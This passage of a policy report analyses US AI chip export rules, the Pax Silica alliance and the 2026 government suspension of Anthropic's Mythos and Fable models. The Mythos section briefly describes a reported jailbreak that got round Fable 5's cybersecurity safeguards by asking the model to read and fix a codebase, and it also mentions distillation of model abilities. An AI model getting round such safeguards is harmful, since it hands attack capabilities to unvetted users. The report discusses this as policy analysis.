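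A buyer in the middle tier could place a small order without a licence or apply for a licence that counted against a national cap. A company that met strict security standards could also apply to become a "validated end user" with its own allowance. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, chips sold to validated companies would not count against their country's cap.

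American companies could place chips in middle-tier countries much more easily. Once approved, a large cloud company from the United States or a top-tier country could put up to 7% of its worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) estimated this at hundreds of thousands of chips. Poland could therefore have hosted far more American-owned chips than its own companies could buy.

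The rule also controlled the trained parameters of closed models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, but it did not cover open-weight models. Harithas expected this to push middle-tier countries towards open models, in which Chinese developers were especially active.

### What 50,000 chips amounted to

BIS measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations it can do in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

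Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the country cap as 790 million TPP. At 15,832 TPP per H100, that is about 49,900 H100s, which the White House rounded to 50,000. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* gives the limit for small orders as 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,699 H100s.

The national cap was a single allowance for 2025 to 2027, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more. Small orders did not count against the cap and had a separate annual limit for each buyer. If thirty universities and hospitals had each imported the maximum, they would together have received about 51,000 H100s in one year, slightly more than the cap allowed their whole country in three.

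Harithas converts the country cap into 21,987 B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. A one-gigawatt data centre can run about 400,000 of them, since each needs roughly 2.5 kilowatts once cooling and networking are included. According to Harithas, the research firm SemiAnalysis expected early in 2025 that more than ten campuses of about that size would open in the United States within two years.

| Route into the middle tier | Limit in TPP | In H100s | In B200s | Share of a one-gigawatt site |
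|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per recipient per year | 26.9 million | 1,699 | about 750 | 0.2% |
| Country cap, 2025–27 | 790 million | about 49,900 | about 22,000 | 5.5% |
| Cap doubled by an agreement with Washington | 1.58 billion | about 99,800 | about 44,000 | 11% |
| One validated company, by the end of 2027 | about 5.1 billion | about 320,000 | about 141,000 | 35% |

The chips allowed under India's three-year national cap would have filled about a twentieth of one such site. An Indian company with validated status could have obtained many more, but it would have had to satisfy four American government departments and show that it was cutting its supply ties with China. It would also have had to meet standards for staff vetting and for the physical and digital security of the chips.

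BIS set the cap in processing power, so it would have covered fewer chips as they improved, but those chips would have done the same amount of work. Harithas argues that the cap would have shrunk to about 13,200 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and then to the equivalent of half that number by 2027, which is slightly misleading. The cap would have shrunk as a share of the world's fast-growing total processing power, however, and it equals only about 0.3% of Stanford's 2026 figure.

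The cap alone would not have kept a determined country from training a large model. A government that gathered all 49,900 H100s in one place and ran them at a third of their top speed would have completed 10^26 operations in about ten weeks. But few governments could have taken over every chip in the country, and chips used for training would not have been available to hospitals, banks and ministries. The strongest models of 2026 also took considerably more than 10^26 operations to train.

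### Objections and repeal

Countries outside the top tier objected quickly. On the day the rule was published, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said they were concerned that it limited some member states' access to chips, and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The Swiss parliament took up the matter in March. Harithas warned that middle-tier countries might build more modest AI industries of their own and gradually move out of American control, even if none openly defied Washington.

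American industry was divided. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, attacked the rule. The AI developer Anthropic supported it, and its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) urged the new administration to keep and strengthen it to limit smuggling and China's access to computing power. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also had a commercial reason to want those limits.

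BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The agency said the tiers would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status, an argument close to the Europeans' own. But it also said the rule would burden American companies, and the repeal suited both Nvidia and a president who wanted to undo his predecessor's work. The lower-tier governments got the repeal they wanted, but their objections may have had little influence on the decision.

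*Trump Rescinds Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, Huawei Chip Exports Crackdown Remains* (Crouse, 2025) named India, Switzerland and Mexico among the countries that escaped the caps. BIS promised a replacement but gave no date or details (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*). In February 2026 it sent a new rule to the White House for review, according to the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026). Officials also considered making large foreign buyers invest in American data centres, which the Diffusion Rule had never required (Tom's Hardware, *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*). The old rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for 18 months, and in June 2026 Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) was still explaining which parts of the chip rules exporters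 had to follow.

### Deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The UAE and Saudi Arabia needed American licences whether or not the Diffusion Rule survived, because BIS had extended chip licensing to most of the Middle East in October 2023. They also had a great deal of money and cheap energy. President Trump visited both countries in the week of the repeal, and the UAE agreed to build a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi with American companies. According to press reports, the planned sales to the UAE were up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with about a fifth for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American firms operating there.

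In return the UAE agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change*, an article on the technology news site 3DTested, describes the condition as a dollar invested in the United States for every dollar spent at home, and concludes that it doubled the price of the hardware. This exaggerates the cost, because an American data centre is an asset that earns money, but a country still needs a lot of capital to accept such a condition.

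The chips arrived more slowly than the announcements suggested. In November 2025, six months after the president's visit, the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements. By Harithas's conversion, each authorisation is nearly three times the ordinary cap that the Diffusion Rule would have set for the whole of the UAE or Saudi Arabia, but less than half of the 84,400 chips that one validated company could have reached by the end of 2027. The first authorisations therefore do not prove that a deal was more generous than the old system's best terms.

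The Gulf states' advantage is hard for other middle powers to copy. Portugal and Poland have no comparable sovereign funds, and a parliament might well refuse to finance data centres in the United States in exchange for chips at home. South Korea has industry to offer instead, but as a top-tier country it already had easy access to chips. A deal is also less urgent for countries that don't need a licence, which include most European countries.

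### The American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration also wants to sell AI systems to many countries on standard terms. A July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department launched that October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. Groups of companies put together "full-stack" packages of AI hardware, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications for sectors such as health care. The department designates the packages it considers to be in the national interest and calls the resulting list a "menu" for American officials to offer foreign governments and companies. It also plans a second kind of group that would form to fill a particular foreign order and supply only the parts needed.

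Designation does not exempt a package from export controls. Pillsbury, a law firm, lists the benefits as priority in licence reviews, government help with winning contracts, and referrals to federal lenders. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) notes that the program excludes Chinese companies and technology. The Commerce Department received 78 proposals between April and June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). That number shows that American companies are interested but does not measure interest among foreign buyers.

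For a middle power without much technical expertise, such as a country building its first government AI service, a full American package could save years of work and come with a loan. It could also make the country more dependent, because it may lose the model, the cloud service and the software updates all at once. A government that buys chips from one country and models from another can lose one supplier and keep the other.

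### The rules in force since November 2026

BIS finally repealed the Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The new rule restores the older licence requirements for much of the Middle East, Central Asia and other regions, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to pass chips on to China. It has no tiers or caps, and it does not adopt the kind of investment scheme officials had considered. It covers the same chips as earlier rules but, following an executive order, uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

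The five countries' own companies now need a US government licence for advanced chips, but American companies operating there do not, provided that the seller reports the transactions. The rule also withdraws several licence exceptions that the Diffusion Rule created, probably including the one for small orders. A Singaporean university that wants a few dozen chips may therefore have more paperwork than under the tiers.

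The rule also closes a large gap by covering rented computing power. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing over the internet was not an export, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains, so a Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent the same chip in Malaysia. Now a seller anywhere in the world needs a licence to sell chips if it knows a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or another embargoed country. By the calculation above, that is about 760 H100s, less than half the old small-order limit. Linked data centres count as one. Services that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social networks, are exempt.

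This part of the rule also applies to a data centre in Norway or Japan that rents computing power to Chinese companies. Existing providers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, or risk losing future supplies. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rental arrangements could be challenged.

| Buyer | Under the Diffusion Rule, had BIS enforced it | Since 19 November 2026 |
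|---|---|---|
| Dutch, Japanese or South Korean company at home | No cap | No licence for the destination |
| Polish, Portuguese, Swiss or Indian company at home | National cap or validated status | No licence for the destination |
| Singaporean, Malaysian or Brazilian company at home | National cap or validated status | Licence |
| American company in Singapore | Allowance for approved global companies | No licence, if the seller reports the sale |
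| Emirati or Saudi company at home | National cap or validated status | Licence, usually backed by a government deal |
| Chinese-owned company in any of these countries | Licence, normally refused | Licence |

Israel should now be in the same position as Poland. It belongs to one of the country groups that needed licences under the older rules, but those rules exempted it as a close partner. The new rule also makes it harder for foundries to accept some advanced designs from companies in countries that need a licence, so a Singaporean chip designer could face American restrictions when ordering from a Taiwanese foundry, even if it never buys an Nvidia chip.

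Singapore has tried to reassure Washington by calling itself a "trusted international business hub" and saying it does not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Josephine Teo, the digital minister, is seeking "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). The rule could end South-East Asia's data centre boom, according to Garekar (2026) in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. Malaysia may have the most to lose, since Harithas described it in early 2025 as on track to become the world's third-largest data centre country by 2026. Experts interviewed for CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) also saw a chance for the region to improve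 its own oversight. Better oversight may be the most useful thing these governments can offer Washington.

### Tiers and deals compared

Buyers had to do less under the tiers than under the Gulf deals. A middle-tier company that wanted more than the national cap had to meet security standards and reduce its use of Chinese equipment, which was expensive but possible for a serious company from almost any country. The Gulf states also had to meet security conditions, and the UAE had to promise investment in the United States. The November rule gives Singapore's government a reason to police its companies more strictly, but it includes no published standard that Singapore could meet to get off the list.

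The tiers were also more predictable on paper, because BIS published the numbers for three years in advance and companies could calculate their country's position. But the system lasted four months, so any company that had planned around the numbers would have had to start again. The Gulf deals depend on relations between leaders and on licences that BIS can change. The November rule lets the commerce secretary add countries to the list after consulting one other senior official. BIS put the rule into force before asking for public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027. BIS also warns in the rule that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in American export controls. The new system is least predictable for countries that host many foreign-owned data centres.

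Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and India gained most from the change, because they escaped the caps without giving anything in return. The UAE and Saudi Arabia also gained, in exchange for concessions they could manage. Countries in the old top tier kept their access but lost their advantage over their neighbours. Singapore and its neighbours lost ground compared with other countries, though a generous licensing policy could still give their companies more than 50,000 chips each.

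American cloud companies did well under both systems, since each gave them easier terms abroad than most local competitors.

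## Pax Silica and its declarations

Pax Silica covers everything AI depends on, from mines and power stations to factories, data centres and models. The US State Department runs it, while the Commerce Department runs export controls. Its founding text, the Pax Silica Declaration, is about 500 words long and is not binding. Signatories agree in general terms to cooperate on supply chains and investment security, and Washington then works out specific projects with individual members.

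### How governments join

Most governments have signed with an American official rather than with the rest of the group. Norway's ambassador signed in Washington on 6 May 2026, and the State Department announced that Norway would play a leading role in finding new supplies of critical minerals (*Norway Joins Pax Silica Initiative*, a copy of the announcement in The Gilmer Mirror, 2026). The Declaration creates no secretariat, budget or voting rule and has no procedure for admitting or expelling members. Founders may still have some say over who takes part. *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, a consultancy's note to clients by Heidlage and Kolluru, reports that two founders asked the United States to limit Taiwan's role at the launch, even though the AI industry depends on Taiwanese factories.

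Accounts differ on which countries founded Pax Silica at its launch on 12 December 2025. Heidlage and Kolluru name five countries that signed alongside the United States, and list Israel, the Netherlands and the UAE among those that attended without signing. The Elcano Royal Institute counts all nine of these countries as founders. The most reliable figure is seven (the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea), which appears in the Australian government's copy of the Declaration and in ITIF's timeline. In January, after Qatar and the UAE had signed, the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, gave a count of nine when it hosted Helberg, which is consistent with seven founders.

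India joined in February, Sweden in March, Finland and the Philippines in April, and Norway in May. The EU, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Portugal, Kazakhstan and six Latin American countries signed within a few days of each other around the second summit on 25 and 26 June. On the summit's first day, Helberg put the total at 22, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). A day later he told the news agency IANS that it was 24, in *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). The named signatories total 26, so the 24 probably leaves out the United States and the EU. Italy signed on 31 July, which would explain ITIF's count of 25 for August.

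### Canada's place as an observer

Canada attended the launch as an observer and has not signed since. This is odd because Canada mines critical minerals, belongs to the Five Eyes and was in the top tier of the 2025 chip rule. The reason remains unclear, as Heidlage and Kolluru also found.

Poor relations with Washington are the most likely reason Canada has not signed. President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada in October 2025, about seven weeks before Pax Silica's launch, and Carney has since argued that middle powers should not compete for American favour. Canada also has less to gain from signing than India or the Gulf states did, since its companies already buy advanced chips without a licence. It is unclear whether Washington withheld an invitation or Ottawa preferred to wait.

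### The promise of access

The most important sentence for middle powers in the *Pax Silica Declaration* is the signatories' promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of technology behind the AI economy. An earlier paragraph lists both frontier models and chips as part of the stack, so the promise covers both.

The Declaration's promise of access is weak, because a government that endeavours to provide access can still refuse it without breaking the promise. The Declaration does not define a trusted partner, and signing it does not make a country one. It also has no timetable, procedure for requests or remedy for a member that loses access. When the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026, the order covered signatories too.

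Indian observers had seen this weakness before the cut-off. In *India Signs the Pax Silica*, an article for Carnegie India, Bhandari (2026) welcomed the sentence as a reversal of the chip tiers, which would have limited India's purchases. He also advised the State Department to assure India that it would not arbitrarily withdraw technology India had adopted. He expected India to hedge in any case, and to exclude Chinese suppliers only for its own reasons, as it had done with Huawei in telecoms.

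Heidlage and Kolluru had expected Pax Silica members to get advanced chips and some relief from export controls, but so far membership has been a poor guide to who can buy chips freely. Singapore was a founding signatory and the UAE joined a month later, yet companies in both countries need an American licence for advanced chips under the November rule. Polish and Swiss companies need none, although neither country has joined.

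In return, the signatories accept equally loose duties. They recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technology, and they intend to strengthen investment security and act against dumping and overcapacity. The Declaration never names China, but these phrases plainly refer to it. The word "respective" lets each government set its own rules, which mattered to the Netherlands because it joined during a dispute with Washington over ASML's sales to China.

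### The Joint Statement and safety norms

At the June summit the United States invited countries to sign a second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. Under the heading "Promoting Pro-innovation Regulation", its signatories support policies that "advance technological innovation and promote investment". They also plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and will look into exporting "our AI stack" together. They endorse both open and closed models, which suits countries that want an open-weight model as a fallback.

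The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". The signatories do use the verb "test", but to say that builders and start-ups should be free to test their own systems. The declaration does not mention outside evaluation, incident reporting, or holding back a model that proves dangerous.

MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. This fairly describes American intentions. Helberg told IANS that there is "no ceiling to technology" and presented AI as a source of growth rather than something to constrain. The declaration's text is milder, because it does not call for repealing or avoiding safety laws. A government could reasonably argue that clear testing rules attract investment, and sign in good faith.

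The count of 35 signatories is better established than the membership figures. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026) that 35 countries and regions signed, including Japan, and Helberg gave the same number. Some of the 35 are not in Pax Silica. Bahrain has not joined the main Declaration, but its ambassador signed the statement with Helberg, according to *Signing of the Joint Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Partnership* (2026) on nasser.bh, the website of Bahrain's national security adviser.

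It is less certain whether the EU signed the Joint Statement. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announces that the EU signed the Declaration, which it presents as a contribution to European "tech sovereignty", but does not mention the Joint Statement. If the EU had signed both, the Commission would probably have said so. However, Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that all the members signed the Joint Statement. It also puts the membership at 35, so it seems to have merged the two lists.

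The doubt over who signed makes little legal difference, because the EU's AI Act applies directly in member states and a non-binding statement cannot change it. Japan had almost nothing to give up under the Joint Statement, since its 2025 AI law relies on guidance and voluntary cooperation and sets no penalties for companies. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is more demanding and requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks, but the Joint Statement would not oblige South Korea to amend it.

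The statement could still affect safety norms, because governments argue from texts they have signed. If a signatory later proposes mandatory testing before release, American officials and companies can remind it that it promised to "champion a pro-growth regulatory environment". The signatory can reply that the same sentence refers to "secure and trusted" AI, but the statement contains no shared commitment to testing that it could cite. This effect is likely to be greatest in countries without an AI law, because a government that has one, or that takes part in a safety institute's work, can point to other commitments.

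Washington has been less relaxed in practice than in the statement. Earlier in June, for national security reasons, it had restricted models that were already on the market. It was asking other governments to regulate lightly while it kept the power to decide what American companies could supply to them.

### The San Francisco Declaration

The San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, of 15 November 2026, is mostly about protecting technology. The seven founders of Pax Silica signed it, along with the next three governments to join, Qatar, the UAE and India. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden would probably sign within days. Most of the governments that joined Pax Silica in 2026 were not among the first ten signatories.

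Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which follows the State Department's press release, describes two kinds of assets that the ten signatories agree to protect. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials, components and manufacturing knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage, or economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that connect them. The second definition also covers the exposure of data, so a foreign company that runs a port's software could fall under it even if it does not deal in chips.

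The ten also proposed five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of advanced AI in important industries
- cooperation across the supply chain
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply-chain security
- the security and resilience of advanced AI

The first group provides a permanent forum for the Joint Statement's approach to regulation. The last group is the closest to AI safety, but the release describes its subject as security and resilience and does not mention testing models before the public can use them.

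The San Francisco text adds working groups to Pax Silica, which could let members deal with one another as well as with Washington. The groups could also expose members to more American pressure. Shared definitions make it easier for American officials to ask Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands to restrict the same exports to China that the United States restricts. A country that holds a chokepoint in chipmaking would then have promised to guard it against outsiders without gaining any new right to use it in bargaining with the United States.

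Neither effect is automatic. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration imposes no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, and that any measures depend on later decisions by the participants. The new licence requirement for Singaporean companies took effect four days after Singapore signed, which suggests that the Commerce Department gives the declaration little weight.

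### Critics and the American reply

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, an essay for the think tank ORF America, Bean reports complaints that the grouping is non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States, and inconsistent in its membership. He disputes only some of them. He argues that a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with a separate agreement for each partner, lets the United States draw on each partner's strengths, such as minerals, chips, logistics or talent.

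That is a good argument for the United States but a weaker one for its partners, because each negotiates alone with the country that controls the chips and the models. In practice, the arrangement is looser than the image of a wheel suggests. According to Middle East AI News, the Emirati delegation at the June summit also met with Finland, India, the EU, South Korea and several other members.

The complaint about membership is harder to answer, since Canada and Mexico, America's neighbours, are outside while Paraguay and El Salvador are in. Taiwan has only observer status. Without binding rules, middle powers cannot enforce the promise of access. But their absence also let India join without giving up its freedom to hedge, and it allows Singapore and Kazakhstan to belong to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a rival grouping that China leads.

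Helberg has answered the charge that Pax Silica serves only American interests by calling it "a two-way street" whose members help to set its priorities. He has also cited Israel and the UAE, which built successful technology sectors with American products, as a "really strong counterexample", Jewish Insider reports. They are weak evidence for Pax Silica itself, because Israel's technology industry is decades older than the grouping and the Commerce Department authorised the first large chip sales to the Emirati company G42 in November 2025, a month before the launch.

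*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain. It predicts that leaving China out will raise costs and make their companies lose customers. The cost forecast is plausible, and Heidlage and Kolluru also expected new supply routes to be more expensive. But "blockade" is too strong a word, because the declarations don't ban trade. In the week of the launch, Trump announced that the United States would not block sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

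### What members have received

Members have so far received more announcements than money, as the main projects show.

| Project | What Washington announced | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Fund | $250 million for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains | Bureaucracy Times found no record of spending |
| Panama cargo scheme | Up to $50 million for AI-assisted checks on shipments | Applications closed; no confirmed winner by 17 November |
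| New Clark City, Philippines | An industrial zone of about 4,000 acres | Planned, with large protests |
| Kazakhstan zone | A joint economic zone for minerals | Announced in June |
| Foundry School | A manufacturing curriculum with Stanford University | Announced in June |

The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into the fund and would work with Congress on the allocation. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) stresses that an announced intention is different from money that Congress has approved or an agency has paid out. The fund is also meant to attract private companies and sovereign wealth funds, and Bean names SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the UAE as proposed investors. The fund will need such investors because a single large AI data centre can cost tens of billions of dollars.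 If they invest, members will have supplied much of the capital for an American-branded fund.

The Panama scheme, which Helberg calls PaxPass, is further along. It would use cryptography to verify shipments and AI to assess their risk, so that trusted cargo could pass through customs faster. The State Department's competition was open only from 12 to 20 August, which probably favoured companies with a proposal already prepared. The official listing gave the programme's total funding as $0, though the department had promised up to $50 million, and Bureaucracy Times could not tell whether the $0 was an error. The system might later spread to other countries, including non-members such as Indonesia.

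Panama would get a modern customs system, and the United States might learn more about where AI chips go. Bean notes that real-time tracking could help enforce export controls. The panopticon effect that Farrell and Newman described in finance could therefore appear in shipping too. Customs decisions would remain subject to national law, but a company left off the system's trusted list would face slower checks, and the proposal does not specify who could see the data or how a company could correct a mistake.

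The Philippine project has provoked the most opposition. More than 70 organisations have formed a network against it, and tens of thousands of people protested in November, according to Maxwell. Opponents fear that the zone will displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people and strain local water and electricity supplies. The government estimates that it could use up to 90 million litres of water a day. In May, Joshua Bingcang, who heads the Philippine agency responsible for the site, said that the United States had asked for American law to apply there and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity. Manila refused but stayed in Pax Silica. Helberg replied that his remarks had been taken out of context and that he only wanted legal certainty for investors.

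Some members have gained influence instead of funds. In February 2026 the Emirati company G42 proposed replacing periodic audits with a system that would show continuously where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. It offered the system as a model for the other members, Middle East AI News reports. If Washington adopted it, a middle power would have helped write the conditions for access to American chips, and other members might have to meet a standard G42 designed around its own data centres.

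## Access to the strongest models in 2026

The Pax Silica Declaration commits its signatories to try to give trusted partners access to frontier models. In 2026, executives at Anthropic and officials at the US Commerce Department decided who could use the strongest models, and they changed their decision four times between April and July.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software and working out how to exploit them, which helps defenders as much as attackers. Anthropic did not think any developer had safeguards precise enough to allow defensive use while blocking attacks, so it did not release the model publicly. It gave access to about 50 organisations, most of them American, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could scan their own code. The Financial Times' *Anthropic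 to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* names Microsoft, Apple, Oracle and JPMorgan Chase among the early users. The only known early user outside the United States was Britain's AI Security Institute, which judged that the model could carry out attacks that would take human professionals days.

By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company says the slow part is now checking, reporting and patching what the model finds. An organisation without engineers to do that work gains little from access.

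On 2 June Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water, health care and communications systems. It chose organisations where a breach of their code would do catastrophic damage, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times, citing a person familiar with the matter, named 14 new countries: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. The companies included Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and the financial networks Euroclear and Swift. The newspaper also reported access for NATO and for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A day earlier, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had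 described ENISA as the first EU agency to get the model.

New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could use the model. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards, so early access gave members a few months to repair their software before attackers had comparable tools. A country that waited three months for access would lose a large part of that time.

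### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has safeguards that block much cybersecurity work. Anthropic removed some of them from Mythos 5, which it offered to a much smaller group.

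Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, that immediately required it to have a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours, according to a letter from five senators (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). Anthropic's other models kept working, so foreign members of Project Glasswing may have kept access to Mythos Preview, the April model, though the company's public statement did not name it.

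Lutnick cited an "unacceptable" risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models or obtain them by diversion, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause was a reported jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the alarm to an Amazon researcher, whose finding reached officials through the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy. A jailbreak that worked broadly would be a good reason to act quickly, because it would give anyone with a Fable 5 account the abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted users of Mythos 5. A senior official also told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI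 models*, that Anthropic had responded badly to the problem and lost the administration's trust.

Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the jailbreak in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow method, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Before the launch, the US government, the British institute and private testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard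 across the industry would stop all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but its comparison with other models was specific enough for officials and rivals to check, and Commerce did not publish evidence against it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Some observers suspected the government of holding a grudge, because the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. But two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, which suggests that the worry about cyber abilities was real and went beyond one company.

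### How using a model became an export

BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it needs a licence for particular transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Lutnick used one against every foreign national, a breadth Just Security calls unprecedented.

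The order also applied to people inside the United States, because the export regulations cover "deemed exports". Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil counts as exporting it to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residence. If Anthropic gives the weights of a controlled model to an Indian engineer working in California on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule stops applying to her if she becomes a permanent resident of the United States. Lutnick's letter explicitly covered releases of the two models to foreign persons, so Anthropic's own foreign staff needed licences.

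The theory works fairly well for an engineer who handles the weights, since anyone with the weights and the model's architecture has the whole model. It works less well for customers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a customer sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and its rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program.

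Commerce could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But a skilled engineer can also, with much effort, reconstruct source code from object code, and BIS does not treat a sale of object code as a release of the source code. According to Harvard Law Review, this comparison damages Commerce's position. I think that is right, although distillation is probably a more practical threat than the comparison implies.

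BIS also had to explain away its view, held since 2009 and repeated in 2011 and 2014, that remote access is not an export. In June 2026 Congress was still considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the bill implies that BIS did not already have that power.

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The first allows licence requirements when the risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, is unacceptable. It does little to explain why users elsewhere, such as a Dutch hospital, would need a licence. The second allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice steps attached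 to that power (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026).

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether using a model is an export. The order's weak legal basis gave foreign users very little protection, because Anthropic obeyed at once and litigation takes longer than the 18 days the controls lasted.

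### Trusted partners and the return of access

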